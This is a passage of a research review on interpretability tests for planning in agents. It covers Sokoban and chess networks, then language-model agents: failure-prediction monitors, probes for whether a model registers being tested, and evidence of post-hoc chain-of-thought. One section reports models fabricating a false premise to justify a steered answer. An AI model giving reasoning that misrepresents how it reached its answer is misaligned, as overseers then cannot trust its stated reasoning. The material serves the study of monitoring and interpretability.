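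The baseline for a recurrent agent in such a game should therefore receive every observation and action since the episode began, usually through its own recurrent network. It should not receive the game engine's complete state, because that would include the enemy behind the wall, and the baseline might then predict better than the hidden state even if the agent were planning. Raiman and colleagues would have needed a baseline with the full history to show that OpenAI Five's hidden state contained more information about coming attacks than its observations did.

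In one of the Sokoban variants that Chung and colleagues built, the display showed the agent's character at a random position within one step of its true one. A recurrent agent could estimate its true position by combining several displays. Its hidden state might then predict its moves better than the current display would, even if the agent had no plan.

### A non-planning agent may also beat the baseline

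In their main experiments, Chung and colleagues used ordinary Sokoban and a baseline that saw the full board and the action the agent had just chosen. They compared four agents, sorted by how they were built and how they played. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, using a learned model of the game. MuZero's designers specified its search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use the model. DRC has no model or search procedure, but it does well in games that reward planning and improves when it has more time to compute. The researchers call this implicit planning. They class IMPALA as non-planning because it has none of these features and usually does poorly in these games.

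The researchers trained the decoder, a small transformer, on up to 50,000 moments of play. Giving it MuZero's plan raised its accuracy on the next five actions from 40 to 87 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if all five actions were right, so if the errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83 and 97 per cent for each action. Thinker's plans brought a similar gain. Both gains are what one would expect if the agents use their plans to choose their actions.

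The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA improved action prediction only moderately, as already described, and did not improve predictions about the blue square. Chung and colleagues leave open two explanations for the moderate improvement. The hidden states may contain plans, or they may describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board.

IMPALA's gain makes it hard to count DRC's gain as evidence of planning. If IMPALA doesn't plan, its gain must come from something else, such as a more convenient description of the board, and the same could be true of DRC. But the label "non-planning" is based on IMPALA's design and typical results, not on an inspection of its network. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another Sokoban agent that, like this IMPALA agent, has no memory from one step to the next. Training the decoder on more data might help separate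 the explanations. With enough examples, it should learn to extract from the raw board whatever a convenient description provides, so a gain that came only from convenience should shrink.

### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent to see whether it had plans. They trained it for 250 million steps, ten times as long as Chung and colleagues trained theirs. The agent has three recurrent layers and updates all of them three times before each action. Each layer's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

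The researchers guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about individual squares, and they chose two targets for every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each target can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means not again in this episode.

These values are known only after an episode ends, so Bush and colleagues let the agent play 3,000 complete episodes and then labeled every earlier step in hindsight. This was easy because Sokoban episodes last at most 120 steps. They did not need bootstrapped labels and could use ordinary linear probes, which work for future targets as well as present ones when complete episodes are available.

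Most of their probes used only the 32 numbers for one square and had just 160 weights. The researchers also fitted probes to the three-by-three patch around each square, and they compared both kinds with baseline probes fitted to the same part of the observation. They tested every probe on 1,000 episodes in levels from a separate collection. Each macro F1 score below averages the scores reported for the five values, and the ranges cover the three layers.

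| Target | Part of the board | Hidden state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| | Three by three | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| | Three by three | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The agent's future route is clearly readable from its hidden state, but the gap to the baseline exaggerates the significance of this result. The baseline probe for a square uses only what is on that square or next to it, and a single square doesn't show where a box will go. The hidden state at the same position can contain information from the whole board, because the network passes information between squares. The baseline therefore has less information than the agent, even though the game is fully observed. Bush and colleagues also tried patches of up to seven by seven squares, which helped the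 baseline much more than the hidden-state probes. But those baselines were still linear, and finding a route around walls is not a linear problem. The nonlinear baseline that Chung and colleagues used, which took the full board as input, would be a harder test.

The agent seems to represent where it will go but not when. Bush and colleagues used linear probes of a layer's entire hidden state to predict the action the agent would take one to ten steps later, and these did only slightly better than probes of the full observation.

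This may explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Both tried to predict whether an agent would step onto a given square, but only one found that the hidden state helped. Chung and colleagues asked whether the agent would get there within five steps, which can't be determined from a map without times. They suggested that the agents ignored the square, but that can't be the whole explanation. Their decoder's input included the blue square's position on the board, so it could in principle have looked up the agent's route at that position. Perhaps it had too few examples to learn to combine the position with the route.

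### Redrawing the map

Bush and colleagues changed this map to test whether the agent follows it. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state at squares along the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had moved that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates in 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

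| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are hard to explain by disturbance alone, because the agent completed the level by the route the researchers had chosen instead of hesitating or failing. In the paper's illustrated examples, probes of the altered hidden state also showed the new route. However, the random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. Some random changes to the short route evidently sent the agent the other way.

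The "never" vector might also work in a simpler way. The agent can't step onto a wall, so every wall square has the label "never", and the vector may partly represent walls. Adding it to the short route could make that route look blocked, and the agent would go round even if the intervention hadn't changed its plan. Leaving out this step reduced success, much more for the agent's own route than for the box's.

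Another set of 200 levels avoids this problem. In each one, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and the agent has to go down the corridor to reach another box. The tempting first move is to push the nearer box onto its target, which permanently blocks the entrance. Without intervention, the agent solved none of these levels. Bush and colleagues then added a direction vector at a single square, representing either the agent stepping into the corridor or the box moving out of the way. They did not use "never". With suitable layers and strengths, the agent solved some of the levels. Damage to a network seldom makes it better at a puzzle, so this is stronger evidence that the agent uses the map. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step was highly successful, while the vector for the box worked no better than a random one.

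### Thinking before the first move

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra updates. The probes' macro F1 rose over these updates for both targets, so the map became a better forecast of what the agent later did, even though neither the situation nor the agent's habits had changed. However, the network may need several updates to process a new board, which could also explain the improvement.

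A test with corridors of different lengths makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The levels had the same trap as before, but with corridors 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively. In the longest corridors, the decoded map at first showed the agent making the fatal push. During the thinking steps, a route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the planned first move changed.

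The agent needs longer when the corridor is longer, which wouldn't be expected if it relied on a fixed response to the entrance. This fits a calculation that moves along the corridor, but it doesn't show that the agent compares alternative plans. The network's connections mostly link neighbouring squares, so almost any calculation that depends on the far end would take longer when that end is further away.

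The map and the benefit from extra time also developed together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate maps solved more additional levels when given extra time. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the interventions.

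### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban is a small game, and DRC's design suits it unusually well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a stronger and more widely used system, Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves, a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. This network chooses a move in one pass, so any look-ahead has to happen across its layers. It learned by imitating the results of searches, which may have encouraged it to develop a similar process internally.

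The researchers used chess puzzles with a single winning line. They discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and kept 22,500 that Leela solved. The target was the third move of the line, the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. The labels came from the puzzle database, so the researchers didn't need to continue the game to get them.

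A simple probe predicted this move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned. But in a puzzle with one winning line, the board determines the best continuation for any strong player, so the probe's success doesn't show that Leela needs to represent the third move to choose the first.

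The main evidence for that is causal. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then took Leela's numbers for one square when it processed the altered board and copied them into its processing of the original. At the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Of the remaining squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

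They also traced part of the route this information takes. In one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, they zeroed the single number that controls the flow from the third move's destination to the first move's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and it usually had a much larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. Other heads carry information between squares that a particular piece could move between. If the third move was a rook move, blocking what the rook heads carried away from its destination did much more harm than blocking the heads for other pieces, as one would expect if the network computes what the rook could do from there.

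These findings apply to selected positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, and did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process they would call search.

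*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they were poor, though still better than on a random network. The results also varied greatly with the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere, and much less in other patterns. Leela therefore seems to look ahead using several partly specialised mechanisms rather than one general procedure.

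Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, and Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. This is some evidence of search, but the same switch would happen if the two moves came from separate rules of thumb. Weakening one move would then lead the network to choose the other, even if it had never compared where they led.

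### Winning lines that the network does not play

A course of action that an agent represents should help to forecast its behaviour only if the agent acts on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show that Leela sometimes doesn't act on what it represents. They worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 that met the same kind of criteria as the solved puzzles in the earlier study. In some of them, the network could have forced checkmate in two moves.

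The earlier tests gave similar results on these failures. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles, and that move's destination again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. So a decoder that read the winning line from the middle layers would have found information the network did represent, but would have mispredicted the network's move.

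Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the winning line. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they shifted the hidden state so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. With the same shift, it also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general collection that no layer had solved, so the shift did more than uncover solutions the network had already found, perhaps because bold moves are so often right in puzzles. The experiment supports the idea that caution causes many of the failures, but it doesn't establish how often the network had already found the solution.

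### Is this planning?

One objection is that DRC and Leela's move network have no separate model of the environment. Chung and colleagues define planning as interacting with a simulator or a learned model of the environment to choose actions, which is close to normal usage in reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues ask only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions, without requiring an explicit model. They point out that definitions in neuroscience and older AI research don't mention a separate model either. Dropping the requirement seems reasonable, since whether an agent plans shouldn't depend on how its designers divided up the network. But the case for planning then depends heavily on showing that the agent does predict and evaluate consequences.

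The evidence for that condition is mainly a set of examples in levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand. In some, the decoded map first shows a short route that would trap the agent, then a longer one that works. In others, the researchers added a wall across the planned route after the first step, and the agent found another way in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples. The decoded map also showed routes between boxes and targets in levels where the agent was not on the board. Some of these routes later vanished, but no habit from the agent's training would obviously produce them.

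A sceptic could argue that a network would produce many of these pictures without evaluating plans, just by extending arrows from boxes and targets and erasing arrows that run into walls. In Sokoban, however, this is closer to evaluation than it sounds. An unbroken line of arrows from a box to a target is in effect a prediction that the box can get there, and erasing a broken line rejects a plan that would fail. It is harder for the sceptic to explain cases where a route is open but using it would block another box, because checking the route alone would not reveal the problem.

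The map also doesn't quite fit Bush and colleagues' definition of a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, because it gives no order. Where two routes lead away from the agent, the map doesn't show which the agent will follow first. "Route map" might describe what they found more accurately than "plan". For Leela, "look-ahead", the term Jenner and colleagues chose, is better supported than "planning".

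It is also unclear how far these results extend. In both chess and Sokoban, players do badly if they don't look ahead, and they can see the whole board. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Unlike their agent, OpenAI Five played with incomplete information, had a hidden state with no layout matching the map, and could not pause the game to compute for longer. These differences could matter, so its long-range forecasts would need their own tests.

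A more direct test of evaluation would change what the agent represents about the outcome without editing its route. In Sokoban, a researcher could alter the hidden state so that the agent represents a target as already occupied, then check whether the route to that target disappears from the map before the agent moves. If the route stayed on the map and the agent still pushed a box along it, the map would be guiding its behaviour without the kind of evaluation that planning requires.

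## Do these tests work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes text that may include reasoning and a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, then reads the tool's output. A coding agent can take fifty turns before a test suite shows whether it has fixed the problem. Researchers can probe such an agent much as they probe a game-playing agent, by replaying the recorded text through the frozen model and adding hindsight labels once they know the outcome, but the scores are harder to interpret.

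One difficulty is that a transformer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, whereas a recurrent agent usually has one per step. The best of many layers will score well partly by luck, so a researcher should choose the layer on data that she doesn't use for the final test. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22.4 million hidden states from two coding models, although they saved only every fifth token. These hidden states are far from independent, since they come from 22,714 runs on only 1,231 tasks.

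The agent's own text may also reveal the answer. An agent that has just written "I'll run the tests again" will probably do so, and a probe of the next hidden state can predict this from that sentence alone. The observation baseline therefore has to be a strong classifier with access to the transcript. A probe can easily beat a word-count baseline even when any competent reader could find the answer in the text.

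### Predicting the need for memory

As a transcript grows, an agent may need to compress old material and later retrieve something it removed. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* tests whether probes can detect either need from the hidden state just before an action. The researchers collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs on 600 questions, and a language model marked the points where the agent needed compression or retrieval. They fitted probes to the 4,096-dimensional hidden state at the last input token of a frozen Qwen3.5-9B, and kept all runs of a question on the same side of each train-test split. The table gives the average AUC over five splits.

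| Input to the classifier | Compression | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| The same, plus the last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of the recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, nonlinear probe | 0.827 | 0.763 |

Context length predicts most of the need for compression but hardly any of the need for retrieval, so the retrieval result is more interesting. The two text classifiers were at a disadvantage because they read only the two most recent rounds of interaction, while the model read everything. But when the researchers cut the model's input to the task description and those two rounds, its hidden states still gave AUCs of 0.776 and 0.761. The model seems to put the recent text into a more usable form than word frequencies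 or an embedding do, although a stronger text classifier might close some of the gap.

The AUC for compression rises from 0.757 at the fourth block of layers to 0.831 at the end. The AUC for retrieval peaks at 0.780 at the sixteenth block and is 0.765 at the end, but the retrieval scores vary by more than 0.05 between splits, so this peak may be due to chance.

Removing history gives a more surprising result.

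| What the model reads | Share of tokens | Compression | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 8.8% | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| Plus the last round | 17.7% | 0.746 | 0.725 |
| Plus the last two rounds | 26.0% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Everything | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |

The task description doesn't change during a run, so a probe given little else can hardly tell one moment from another. For retrieval, such a probe still achieves more than three quarters of the full-context probe's advantage over guessing. Much of the apparent signal about the present moment may therefore come from recognising which tasks tend to need retrieval.

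The labels also limit the claim because they record another language model's judgement of the transcript. The probe learns to predict that judgement, which may differ from what the agent needed. In the memory system that the researchers built from these probes, Qwen3.5-9B reads the transcript while a separate model does the task. Its success shows what a reader can infer from the transcript, and the system could succeed even if the acting model hadn't registered any need. The paper reports no intervention on the hidden state, so its claims are predictive rather than causal. Its test for comparing different amounts of history used only five splits, so it couldn't produce a p-value below 0.0625, however consistent the difference.

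### Foreseeing failure or recognising a hard task

Silva and colleagues make a stronger claim about foresight, that their agents represent programs they have not yet written. The agents repaired real software, and the researchers ran each program's tests after every edit. They trained linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later. For one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for the current program was about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of tasks. At 25 steps ahead, it was about 0.55 and 0.65.

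Shuffling the labels brought the AUC down to 0.50, but this control can't rule out simpler explanations. The median run had only two edits, and a program's label stays the same until the next edit. A probe that detects whether the present program works will therefore often be right about the program 25 steps later. The scores also level off instead of falling to chance. At 50 steps ahead, they were still about 0.52 and 0.60, which suggests the probes partly detect something that doesn't change during a run, such as the difficulty of the task.

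*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tests this explanation on some of the same recordings. Laguna-XS.2 and a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. With repeated attempts, researchers can test whether a probe predicts which runs will fail when the task and the model are the same.

The paper illustrates the problem with two tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. An agent solved one of them in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor ignores what the agent does and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18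 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half. The predictor ranks the last pair in the wrong order. The AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within either task it is 0.50.

In general,

pooled AUC = w · (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUC across tasks)

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the Django example w is 0.18, but with 500 tasks it shrinks to about 0.0007. At that size, raising the AUC within tasks from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled figure. The usual score is therefore almost blind to what a monitor of ongoing runs should detect.

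The researchers recorded hidden states at the end of the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, at four depths in the network, and fitted linear probes to them. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only the number of turns, the position in the transcript and the logarithm of that position. On Laguna's runs, this length baseline had a higher pooled AUC than the best probe at all four turns, by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029. Within tasks, the baseline's AUC was only 0.502 to 0.503.

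The probes did little better within tasks, with an average AUC of 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of turn and layer, in Qwen, was significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUC of 0.551. The method worked, since a probe given a feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000. Laguna's 142 usable tasks were enough to rule out an AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal of, say, 0.53.

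Each task appeared on only one side of the split, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising which tasks were hard. But some signs of difficulty carry over to new tasks. For example, the hidden states revealed almost perfectly which software repository the agent was working on, and problems in some repositories may be harder than in others. A probe that learns such signs can predict failure on a new task by detecting the situation, which is one of the earlier explanations for a correct forecast.

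But a near-chance result within tasks doesn't prove that the agent lacks information about its own prospects. After one turn, ten attempts at the same task may differ by only a few sentences, and whether each succeeds may depend on random choices the model makes later. In that case, no decoder could do much better than chance. In another set of runs, by three Llama-3 models, predictions did improve in later turns. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, predictors based on the transcript had a within-task AUC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten.

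Other impressive results need the same check. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting, from the end of the prompt, whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. A baseline that used prompt length scored 0.657. But length is only one sign of difficulty, and a probe tested on first attempts at different tasks can score well by detecting which tasks are hard.

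*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for predicting two agents' failures after one round of TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. These scores also come from comparing runs of different tasks. They could still reflect some real foresight, because both agents used small models, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty* finds that weaker models' failures are easier to predict. Across 17 models on another benchmark, transcript-based predictors had a within-task AUC of 0.832 for the weakest model, but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

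Recognising hard tasks helps decide where to spend computing time. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 162 tasks under a policy that used difficulty estimates, compared with 53 when it tried the tasks in turn. Stopping Laguna's runs early would be worthwhile only if the monitor had a within-task AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

### When the prompt changes

Researchers would like to fit a probe once and reuse it in a new setting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests how much the result depends on the wording used to build the probe, using probes for whether a language model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a probe by taking the model's average hidden state on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates new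 prompts of the two kinds.

Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs while keeping the task text identical. When two directions in the model's hidden state were built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks, their cosine similarity was 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way. Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

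The wording could also reverse a conclusion about model size. On four Qwen2.5 models, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between the score and the logarithm of the model's size. Another pair, with the same announcement of a test, gave −0.82. Across the experiment, the choice of model accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Using more tasks would hardly help, because the models' ranking changed with the wording.

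Another problem was that a word-counting classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt Noël used for scoring with an AUC of 0.993, so a direction that tracked only their format might also score well. Noël checked this by building directions from randomly flipped labels and scoring them the same way, at the best layer. On average, these directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt layout.

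The main figures come from only four models in one family. Two more families showed the same general pattern, but the effects differed in size. Noël also studied differences between averages, and a probe fitted to many wordings might be more stable. About 27 per cent of the variation in direction was common to all the wordings, so there may be something stable to find. The experiment doesn't show that models fail to represent being tested.

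A probe may therefore stop working when a developer changes the agent's instructions, adds a tool or moves the agent to a different program. A good score on new tasks with the old prompt does not justify reusing the probe after such a change. Silva and colleagues' probes did transfer between two collections of programming tasks. Their AUCs for passing tests and for reducing the number of failing tests fell by only 0.04 to 0.09. But the same software ran the agent on both collections, so the instructions surrounding the tasks probably changed little, and signs of difficulty may also have transferred. The researcher should fit the probe on several prompts and test it on held-out prompts, just as she would hold out whole games.

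### Is the answer there before the reasoning?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for the answer in hidden states from before the reasoning begins. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that hidden states at the prompt predict many features of the later response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the final multiple-choice answer. They call this planning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found much less evidence of it. In most tasks, hidden states at the start of the reasoning were poor predictors of its length. The two exceptions were tasks in which longer inputs need longer reasoning, so a probe could succeed just by detecting input length.

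*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the answer comes before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues gave five models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement about sports was plausible. A linear probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.98 on two kinds of question, between 0.81 and 0.96 on a third, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

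They also shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction while the models generated text. This changed the answer more often than shifts of equal size in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Sometimes the model then wrote a false premise to support its new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

These experiments make it likely that the direction affects the answer, but they don't establish that the model had already settled on an answer. The researchers shifted the hidden state at every token after the prompt, so they may have influenced the answer as the model wrote it. On questions about anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect, yet every model changed more than half of its answers when Cox and colleagues substituted flawed reasoning. "Inclination" might be a better word than "commitment". The main results also don't include a comparison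 between the probes and a classifier that reads only the question.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for whether a model calls a tool, a decision more relevant to agents. A linear probe could predict the decision before the model wrote its answer, and in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting the hidden state changed the behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

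*Why2Speak* (2026) compares a probe with a classifier of the input text, for a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. When the model had to decide without reasoning, and so was about to give its decision, the probe predicted that decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. When the model could reason first, a probe at the same point added little to what could be predicted from the text.

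Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether such probes detect a decision or just the next thing the model will write. They used puzzles with several possible answers and read the hidden state just before the model named a wrong candidate for the first time, when it had not yet named the right one. They fitted one small probe to predict the next candidate named and another of the same design to predict the final answer. The table gives accuracy for answers that turned out to be correct, with chance level in brackets.

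| Model | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

This is the strongest negative result, because Han and colleagues also checked that their probe could have found the final answer. When they added an artificial signal for the answer to Qwen's hidden states, the probe's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. With a signal one tenth as strong, it rose to 31.7 per cent. The model could still hold the answer in a form that the probe can't read. In an exploratory test, they replaced the hidden state in one layer with the hidden state from just before the model named a different candidate. The model then named that other candidate next in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent.

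They found the opposite pattern in another model, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions covering many school and university subjects. They read hidden states throughout the reasoning, at points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. Accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent, so it had not simply learned to solve the questions.

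The difference might depend on how much the model needs its reasoning. On the puzzles, Llama did no better than guessing when it had to answer at once, so there was probably no answer to find early on. Cox and colleagues' models could answer most of their questions without reasoning, and their probes did worst where reasoning helped most. But this explanation fits less well with another of Han and colleagues' results, in which their probe found no sign of the final answer to similar multiple-choice questions at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning (26.6 per cent, where guessing gives 25). Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by testing two models on both kinds of problem, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the puzzles, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown.
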